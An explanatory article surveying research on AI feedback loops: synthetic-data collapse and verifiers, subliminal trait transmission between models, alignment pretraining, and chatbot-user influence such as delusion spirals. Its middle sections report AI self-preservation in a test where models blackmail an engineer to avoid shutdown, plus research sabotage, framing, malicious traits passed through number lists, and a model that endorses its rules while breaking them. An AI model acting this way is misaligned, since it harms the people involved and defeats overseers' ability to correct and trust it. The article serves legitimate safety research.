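Developers can also filter synthetic data with a checker, often called a verifier. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 54 right and 12 wrong, and 82% of the remaining answers are right. If the next model reproduces that proportion and the same checker filters its answers, the share rises to 93%. Each pass multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 90/30, or 3. An imperfect checker improves the data as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

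A checker that filters model-written answers adds outside information if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, it only makes the dataset smaller. When the answers are computer programs, the checker can run them, and whether a program crashes doesn't depend on the probability the model assigned to it. A database of facts or a person who knows the subject can also act as the checker.

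Now suppose the checker is a copy of the model. Of the 40 wrong answers, 20 are random slips and 20 follow from a false fact the model has learned, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The copy rejects the slips but accepts the answers about Sydney, because it has learned the same false fact. Of the 80 answers that remain, 75% are correct, so average accuracy has improved, but the share with the false fact has risen from 20% to 25%. More rounds won't lower that share, because the copy accepts all the remaining answers. If the model occasionally answers "Canberra", the copy rejects that too, which removes the only evidence that could have corrected the error.

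A model can still usefully check its own work, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. This helps it catch the slips, but not the false fact.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues derived conditions under which even a weak verifier can select data good enough to train a model that outperforms the one that wrote the data. They tested this on calculating the eigenvalues of matrices and on summarising news. In both tasks, training on unfiltered model outputs caused collapse, and filtering with an imperfect verifier could prevent it. Eigenvalues are easier to verify because a computer can check them exactly, whereas the assessment of a summary depends on who or what judges it.

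*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies many rounds of training on model-written data checked by an external verifier, either a person or a better model. The verifier prevents collapse and improves the model early on. In the long run, the model converges on what the verifier treats as correct, so if the verifier is biased, the gains stop or even reverse. The loop is then stable in the sense used earlier, but it converges on the wrong result. The verifier's quality therefore matters more the longer the loop runs.

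A verifier may not always be necessary. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes training a copy of an image generator on the generator's own outputs, measuring how the copy drifts, and steering the original in the opposite direction. In tests, this prevented the decline over successive generations. But the loop in those tests still included the original real images, so it wasn't fully closed to outside information.

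### Synthetic text in large-scale training

Laboratory loops, like most of the mathematical models, usually follow a single chain of models from one family. The web has many sources, so the damage there could be smaller or larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment by Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) in which models that learned from a few synthetic sources were more fragile than models that learned from many. Text from competing chatbots might therefore do less damage than the early experiments suggest. Having many sources would offer less protection if the chatbots had the same faults, as they may if their developers used similar data.

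Experiments on large-scale pretraining come closer to commercial practice, although most cover only one round. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The synthetic text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbook-style passages that a model had written itself. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But with large datasets, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same performance five to ten times faster. Models trained only on textbook-style text made notably worse predictions in many subject areas.

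Rephrased text probably does better because its content still comes from the original page, so even rare facts can survive if the rewriting is accurate. When a model writes a textbook passage from scratch, it generates the content as well as the wording, and that content will tend to be what the model already assigns high probability.

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is largely consistent with that study, even though performance in its pretraining experiments fell as the synthetic share rose, because its synthetic text came from a collection of model-written textbook passages, articles and stories. Zhu and colleagues also found that certain short word sequences were far too common in the synthetic text. To fix this, they started from human text and had a model replace only tokens to which it assigned high probability. Training on the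 edited text improved performance, and they proved for a simplified model that the error stays bounded.

Developers have described similar methods. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), synthetic text made up 40% of the pretraining mixture of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, and rewritten web pages another 15%. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested rephrasing for its model Kimi K2 in 2025. A model trained on ten rewordings of the same material answered about 29% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with about 24% after ten passes over the original wording. Moonshot also compared rewritten passages with their sources to check that the meaning had survived. Both reports are companies' accounts of what worked for them, and neither includes a test over several generations of models. More recent disclosures, such as OpenAI's list of the models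 that wrote data for GPT-6 Astra, name the source models but give no comparable measurements.

*Position*, the paper that counted eight definitions of collapse, argues that developers already rule out the most widely publicised scenarios by keeping their old data after each generation and spending heavily on selecting better data. The argument is convincing against total collapse but weaker against slow losses of rare content, which good average performance can hide.

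AI text that enters training data by accident is harder to control than synthetic data a developer has commissioned. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* quotes the researcher Pablo Villalobos, who expects the filters that already remove spam to catch low-quality AI text too. Fluent AI text with an ordinary factual error would presumably get past these filters. The article also notes that nobody knows whether synthetic data could entirely replace human data once developers run out of new text.

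*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported on a method for countering model collapse, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* after circulating in 2025 as a preprint called *ForTIFAI*. In ordinary training, a model keeps learning from words that it already predicts with great confidence, and model-written text is full of such words. The method, truncated cross-entropy, gives these words less weight so that training focuses more on less predictable ones. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before showing signs of collapse. The method only delays collapse, because it can't restore rare content that is missing from the data.

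Caswell reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* (2026) that tiny amounts of real human data may prevent collapse. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi had already proved in *Lost in Retraining* (2025) that a single real data point can be enough for a class of statistical models that includes the bell curve. This agrees with Turgeman and Tirer's result on mixed data, but their calculation also showed that recovery with a tiny share of real data can be far too slow to matter in practice.

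### Subliminal learning

All the filters described so far inspect the content of the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case in which a model picked up a preference from data that showed no sign of it. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

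The same thing happened with a harmful trait. A teacher that had learned to give malicious answers wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, while students trained on a normal model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) notes that such transmission also occurs through computer code, written-out reasoning and images.

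The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. Let θ be the base model's parameters and d the small change to them that produced the owl-preferring teacher. On any prompt, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by approximately Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student that also starts at θ and takes one small training step to match those outputs changes its parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction and d is the squared length of Jd, which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

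The theorem covers a single small training step, and real fine-tuning takes many, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect persists over many steps. In the experiments, a model that read the lists in its prompt, without training on them, did not pick up the preference, which suggests that the signal isn't a hidden message in the usual sense.

So filtering out every example that mentions a trait can't guarantee that the trained model won't acquire it. A developer can instead generate the data with a model that started from different parameters than the student, or avoid teachers with unwanted traits. A new pretraining run should also prevent the trait from being passed on, because it normally begins with fresh random parameters. The risk is greatest in post-training, where several versions of one base model may be trained on each other's answers.

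Xie and Hu distinguish subliminal learning from model collapse because subliminal learning takes only one round of training and needn't make the student worse at anything. They leave open whether a trait survives several rounds, so it isn't yet known whether a subliminal loop strengthens or weakens a trait (a gain above or below 1). The recursive experiments don't settle this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Briesch and colleagues gave every generation new starting parameters, so their models lacked the shared starting point that subliminal learning requires. Shumailov and colleagues met that condition by using descendants of one pretrained model, but they measured perplexity, not traits.

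## Experiments on how writing about AI changes AI behaviour

In the owl experiment, a preference passed between models through text that never mentioned it. Pretraining datasets also contain many novels, news stories and research papers that explicitly describe AI systems lying to people or resisting shutdown. Several research groups have tested whether a model trained on such descriptions behaves as they describe.

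### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers don't want. In a 2025 essay on what he called self-fulfilling misalignment, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that text about misaligned AI may help to make models misaligned. People write that advanced AI will deceive its makers or seek power. In Turner's account, a model learns to predict this text in pretraining, including what an AI character tends to do next. Post-training then gives the model the role of an AI assistant, and in situations that post-training didn't cover, the model falls back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text. When a test finds deception, the result seems to confirm what the writers predicted, and reports of the test become training text for later models. Turner described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's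 *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a related argument in the 2025 essay *the void*.

The writers' predictions could also come true for a different reason. An AI with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if nobody switches it off, so a capable model might resist shutdown even if it had never trained on a story in which an AI does so. Finding misbehaviour in a test doesn't show which explanation is correct. To find out, researchers have to train models on data that differs only in its text about AI, then compare how the models behave.

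### Changing only the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on data that differed in what it said about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion in midtraining, the last part of pretraining, which uses more carefully chosen text. The baseline model had ordinary data. For another model, a keyword filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data. It rejected any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". Two more models had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

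To measure the effect, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts about AI safety and had it write 4,174 questions. Each question puts an AI in a situation with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each of them, other language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news reports, science fiction and film summaries, and included the AI's reasons. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook. The researchers wrote no documents for these held-out questions, so they could check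 whether an effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

All the models then went through the same post-training on example conversations and preference data. The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It also includes a model that got the bad examples only in midtraining.

| Training data | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training | Held-out questions after post-training |
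|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples added only in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. It extended to the held-out questions, and most of it survived post-training. It also survived further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions, which can accidentally undo safety training. However, the good examples lowered the average score on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

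### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. Choosing at random would give the misaligned action half the time, so the baseline model, at 45%, only slightly preferred good behaviour. Adding bad examples throughout training raised the rate to 51%, about chance. On the held-out questions the rate did not change, and after post-training the model trained on bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline.

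The model that got bad examples only in midtraining fits the hypothesis much better. Its misalignment rate rose well past 50% on both sets of questions and stayed about ten percentage points above the baseline after post-training. Both models with bad examples trained on about 500 million tokens of them in midtraining, but the other model had already trained on 5 billion more. Strangely, the model with eleven times as many bad examples was less misaligned, both before and after post-training.

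Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. Similarly, some exposure to toxic language in pretraining can help a model learn what to avoid. This can't explain the difference that existed before post-training, for which they have no clear explanation. Chance may have played a part, because they trained each model only once, at a cost of roughly $35,000. Their error bars cover differences in prompt wording, not between training runs.

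If the result holds up, the amount of text about misaligned AI is a poor guide to how that text affects models. Including warnings early enough in training could even improve a model's behaviour after post-training. The loop would then have negative gain, meaning that predictions of misaligned AI would make it less likely.

Only the filtered model provides evidence about text written by people. Its rate was 14 points below the baseline on the article questions and 18 points below on the held-out ones, but after post-training the gap was only about four points. The filter was also crude. One of the documents it removed was a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics, illustrated with a robot that finds land mines. The experiment therefore can't show whether the harm came from stories about hostile machines, technical papers or news. Part of the gap may also come from the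 test, which presented every question with its two options in both orders. This pulls a model that tends to pick the first option towards 50%, and the baseline model had the strongest bias of this kind.

The test is a choice between two written options. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that one option is clearly good and the other clearly bad, but it also means that a model can score well just by recognising the expected answer, which is much easier than behaving well through hours of work with nobody watching.

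Language models also wrote the questions and the documents, and the documents closely followed the questions. Even the held-out questions shared their author, format and general subject with the others. This similarity seems to matter, because the tailored documents worked much better than the stories about admirable AIs that Tice and colleagues used in a separate comparison, which included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion.

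Still, the questions measure more than familiarity with their format. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned this way gave many more misaligned answers to the questions. Even the model that had trained on the good examples became harmful.

### A test on a larger model

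In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with the same kind of documents on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another trained on the same amount of bad ones, and a third skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

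On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. This pattern broke down as the tests became less like the documents. In most of the chat tests, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. In a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the bad examples led to better answers than the good ones. The good examples did help in a blackmail scenario. When the models acted as agents, taking several steps with tools, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

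These results are hard to explain if the model simply imitates the AIs in its training text. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make the model more familiar with the ways AI can go wrong, which helps it learn good behaviour later. OpenAI also raised the less welcome possibility that the documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, and the experiment can't rule this out. It also can't rule out that the documents would have an effect at a larger scale or earlier in training.

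### Blackmail and the origin of bad behaviour

The best-known example of apparent self-fulfilment is a test scenario from Anthropic. A model works as an email agent at a fictional company, where it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In Anthropic's 2025 study of such scenarios, models including its own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers describe what they changed between the two models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on this family of tests.

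The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the test, kept the responses in which Claude resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of them. The average rate of misaligned actions across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses to the same kinds of scenarios also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

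A very different dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%. Claude checked its own answers, but against an outside text, which the copy in the Sydney example lacked.

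Training on scenarios like those in the test made the test results misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model then had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The training had nearly eliminated blackmail in the test but left much of the underlying problem in place. The same concern applies to the experiment by Tice and colleagues, because the researchers wrote its documents to match the article questions.

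Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. It is unclear why stories worked here but did poorly for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories explained the characters' reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

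The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the last explanation and have decent evidence for it. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test involved tools. Further reinforcement learning improved behaviour, which would be unlikely if reinforcement learning had caused the problem. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour was tied to the name.

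They also infer that the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but their experiments don't test this. They added stories about good AIs without removing any about bad ones, and the added stories might help even if the model had picked up blackmail from thrillers about human criminals. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same data, except with fiction about hostile AI removed for one of them, and put both through the blackmail scenario. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest, but it removed everything about AI, not only fiction, and its models were too small for this kind of scenario.

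### Filtering the discourse or adding to it

If writing about AI does affect models, people could write less about the dangers, or developers could change what they train on. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues against the first course. Thousands of stories about good and bad AIs already exist, so one more has very little weight, and getting people to think about the future of AI does more good than the story could do harm. If the effect turns out to be serious, developers can clean their training data. The point about a single story is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the whole body of such writing matters. The case for acting on the data is stronger, because a developer can change a dataset without asking anyone to keep quiet. (Tice and colleagues had some of their test questions generated from *AI 2027*, so the scenario has already become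 material for testing models.)

Adding good examples worked better than filtering in these experiments. In the pretraining experiment, good examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions to 9%, while filtering lowered it to 31%. Doing both lowered it to 4%, but after post-training the combination was no better than good examples alone. Filtering also removes information that a model may need to recognise bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrow filters, for example to remove detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

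Filters can miss subliminal learning, and they can also miss documents that are harmless individually but harmful together. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless-looking facts about a person, such as a favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the facts described Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

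Developers who add text also have to decide when to add it. Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked well even in the last 1% of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that starting earlier can matter with another kind of text. They had a model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining dataset, judging what each document said by a written set of values. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. A model that got the same comments only in midtraining did not improve, and scored 19 points lower. With a smaller model and less data, the gap was only about four points. Adding the comments late was still enough to make a model harder to trick into answering harmful requests.

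The two findings may be compatible. The documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training resembled the test questions, whereas the dilemmas required the model to apply its values to new situations. Early training might matter more for that, but too few models have been tested to tell.

Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the example conversations used in post-training didn't match the character in the comments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules for the models' behaviour. They found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which rules the documents had discussed.

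The main worry about adding text to training data is that a model may learn its makers' description of it and still act differently. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this with an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter that sets out which crew should get each run, regardless of price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether to follow the charter or the price. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

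They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by cases in which the cheaper crew won against the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as well as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The documents did help in another experiment, where the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. A model that had trained on documents about all seven followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without the documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two rules without worked examples. The shipping task is artificial, most of the results come from a single training run, and commercial developers may have better methods. But real post-training data are also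 likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong behaviour, and the results suggest that a few of these can outweigh many documents describing the intended behaviour.

Anthropic has seen a milder version of this gap in its own models. After training on the constitution documents, the models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the tests.

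## Models of mutual influence between people and chatbots, and their tests on chat logs

The calculations about fresh human data assumed that chatbots don't influence people. Several research groups have built mathematical models without this assumption, and a few have looked for two-way influence in records of real conversations.

### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model then learns from the resulting defaults.

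Another example from Perdomo and colleagues is a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads, which makes this a damped loop with a gain of 0.2. A model trained on those tosses forecasts 70%. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time, so the next model forecasts 74%, the one after it 74.8%, and the forecasts settle at 75%. At that point, which they call a stable point, the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it.

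A stable point can hide the model's influence. The 75% forecast would pass tests on current data, although five of those percentage points exist only because of the forecast. The average squared error is smallest at a forecast of about 83%. That forecast is too high, since the coin then lands heads about 77% of the time, but it makes the coin more predictable. A developer who took the model's influence into account and cared only about this error would therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

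Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The curvature γ describes how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, which the condition keeps below 1. Retraining therefore settles if people react weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best parameters.

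Without this condition, retraining can cycle between the same predictions forever. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Traffic forecasts could work this way if every driver avoided any road where a jam was predicted. The next model would be trained on data from an empty road and predict no jam. All the drivers would then return and cause a jam, and the forecasts would keep alternating.

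The theorem doesn't cover chatbots, because a neural network's error doesn't have the required curvature. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any assumption fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

The original theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer deploys it. This assumption matters more for beliefs, because people who have talked to a chatbot for years don't return to their earlier beliefs when a new version replaces it. The theory also describes the population as a whole. Dean and colleagues contrast this with models that track how each user changes.

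### A threshold for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues modelled how individual beliefs build up over time as a group of users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. A user's private belief is the average of their own measurements, and their aggregate belief combines this average with what the AI system reports. The AI system learns only the users' aggregate beliefs.

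Each belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which represents the amount of evidence behind it. Agents weight each estimate by its precision, but first multiply other agents' precision by a trust factor. The trust matrix W lists these factors, with a row for each agent who listens and a column for each agent who speaks. In the version for chatbots, the AI system trusts each user by a factor λ1, each user trusts the AI system by a factor λ2, and users don't talk to each other. If p lists the private precisions and q the aggregate ones, then

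q (next round) = p (next round) + W × q (this round)

The users mistakenly count evidence twice. Suppose Ana's measurements suggest a high number. The AI system learns this from her and reports a slightly higher number to everyone. Ana takes the report as independent support and becomes more confident. The AI system then learns from her new confidence. The other users' beliefs now also reflect some of Ana's evidence, so the AI system counts it again when it learns from them.

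N is the number of agents, including the AI system. On each round trip, the evidence in the AI system's belief reaches N − 1 users with weight λ2 and returns from each of them with weight λ1. The gain is therefore (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2, and the threshold is

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

With 100 users and one AI system, mutual trust of 0.09 gives a gain of 0.81, and all aggregate beliefs converge to the truth. Mutual trust of 0.11 gives 1.21, and the aggregate beliefs lock in on a false value with probability 1. Above the threshold, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so new evidence eventually has almost no influence. (The theorem in the paper prints the symbol for the private mean, but private beliefs always converge to the truth, because they average more and more independent measurements. The result holds for aggregate beliefs.)

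However, the false value may be very close to the truth. With trust of 0.11, the equations imply that the final belief is typically about as accurate as an average of everyone's first 21 measurements, or 2,100 measurements in total. Its error is then only about 2% of the typical error of a single measurement. The danger is much greater if the early evidence was misleading or the truth later changes, because the group has become too certain to correct itself.

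Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to exceed, since with 100 users, mutual trust need only be just over a tenth. This holds only if the AI system treats its users' beliefs as separate pieces of evidence and adds them up. If it averages them instead, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the gain is λ2. Lock-in then occurs only if users trust the AI system more than themselves, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows, and note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

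### Simulated users and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with opinions written in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and issued a combined statement, and the simulated people then revised their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

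On one topic, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The formal model doesn't explain this shift, because giving everyone's opinion equal weight can't move a balanced group to one end of the scale. The way GPT-4.1 Nano summarised or revised opinions probably contributed to the shift. The simulated people also received no new evidence, so the simulation shows that opinions converged, but not whether contrary evidence would have changed them.

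Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on a third-party site. They used a language model to extract the concepts in the conversations, then arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. By their main measure, users' messages are diverse if two randomly chosen concepts usually lie far apart in the tree.

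The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates with enough data. Gradual changes, such as a shift in who used the site, can't easily explain such sudden turns. The researchers also tested whether the updates affected individual users among the most active 1%. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not.

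These results don't show that data influenced by earlier chatbots reached the new models. Qiu and colleagues had no record of what OpenAI trained each version on. Diversity could have fallen at the updates simply because OpenAI changed the post-training, which may have led the new versions to answer differently and users to write about different things. What people type can also change without any change in their beliefs.

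WildChat therefore offers some evidence that chatbots influence what users write, but no direct evidence that this writing affects later chatbots. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell, and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials. One trial could compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data include recent conversations with users.

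### Loops within a conversation

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied mutual influence on a much shorter timescale. They obtained 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was sentient. About 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages did.

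Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots influence users' delusions or only echo users who were already delusional. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages are also delusional, with an effect that fades over time. A two-way version, which includes the chatbot's influence on the person, fitted the chat logs much better than a one-way version without it. The test statistic was 2,988, where anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant.

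The table shows the results for the two-way version. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced party sends before the effect of an earlier message falls by half. The last column shows the average combined effect of all earlier messages.

| Direction of influence | Half-life | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 0.5 messages | 1.3 times |
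| Chatbot to person | 0.8 messages | 1.5 times |
| Person to own later messages | 2.4 messages | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.5 messages | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the person had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded quickly. The chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep the delusion going. These results suggest that a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself matters at least as much as sycophancy, which public discussion usually blames. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

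The study can show that one party's messages help predict the other's, but not that they cause them. Something else, such as a change of subject, could make both parties' messages more delusional. The labelling may also have exaggerated the influence. The labelling model was given the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the person's next message look more delusional than it was. Because all the participants had had relatively severe delusions, the results don't show how common such loops are.

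This loop also runs without retraining. Earlier messages influence the chatbot only because they are part of the text it is responding to. Starting a new conversation would remove most of that influence, unless the product carries over memories from earlier ones. The delusions could affect a later model only if a developer trained it on these conversations or on the users' ratings of them.

### Several chatbots or one

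In the lock-in model, everyone consults the same AI system and ends up with the same belief. Competing chatbots could instead drive groups of users apart. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could become self-reinforcing. People with different politics choose different chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its own users' feedback. If the chatbots then differ enough for people to notice, people's next choices divide them further.

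In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, participants chose chatbots partly by politics. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose Claude, and Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of identical models from three open model families. One copy in each pair learned from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The copies chose different answers on 12% to 41% of 160 survey questions kept out of training, depending on the model family. The average difference went in the expected political direction in all 15 runs. With gentler training, which was tested on two models, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions.

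The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and the simulated feedback was even more one-sided than the split suggests. Every simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer had the most support among Democrats in real surveys, and simulated Republicans did the same for their party. An answer with 55% support within a party could therefore receive the same unanimous approval from its simulated members as one with 95%, so the feedback exaggerated mild majorities before the models were trained on it.

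Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots to see what happens when sorting and feedback continue together. Small initial differences between the chatbots grew if users reacted strongly to political differences and the chatbots adapted strongly to their audiences, and faded otherwise. The experiment with real people can't show which case is realistic, because its participants may have reacted strongly to small differences or weakly to large ones. It is also untested whether people would notice and react to the differences this feedback produces.

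Pooling feedback from all users largely removed the difference between the copies. In a test with a smaller model, two copies trained on feedback from separate audiences gave different answers to 32% of the questions, compared with 4% when both learned from the whole population's feedback. However, pooling also puts all users back into a single feedback loop.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models such a shared loop. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their belief with the beliefs of people they know and an AI system's answer. The AI keeps retraining on everyone's current beliefs. The best possible result is the average of all the original evidence. If a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves, the population as a whole typically ends up giving the majority's evidence too much weight.

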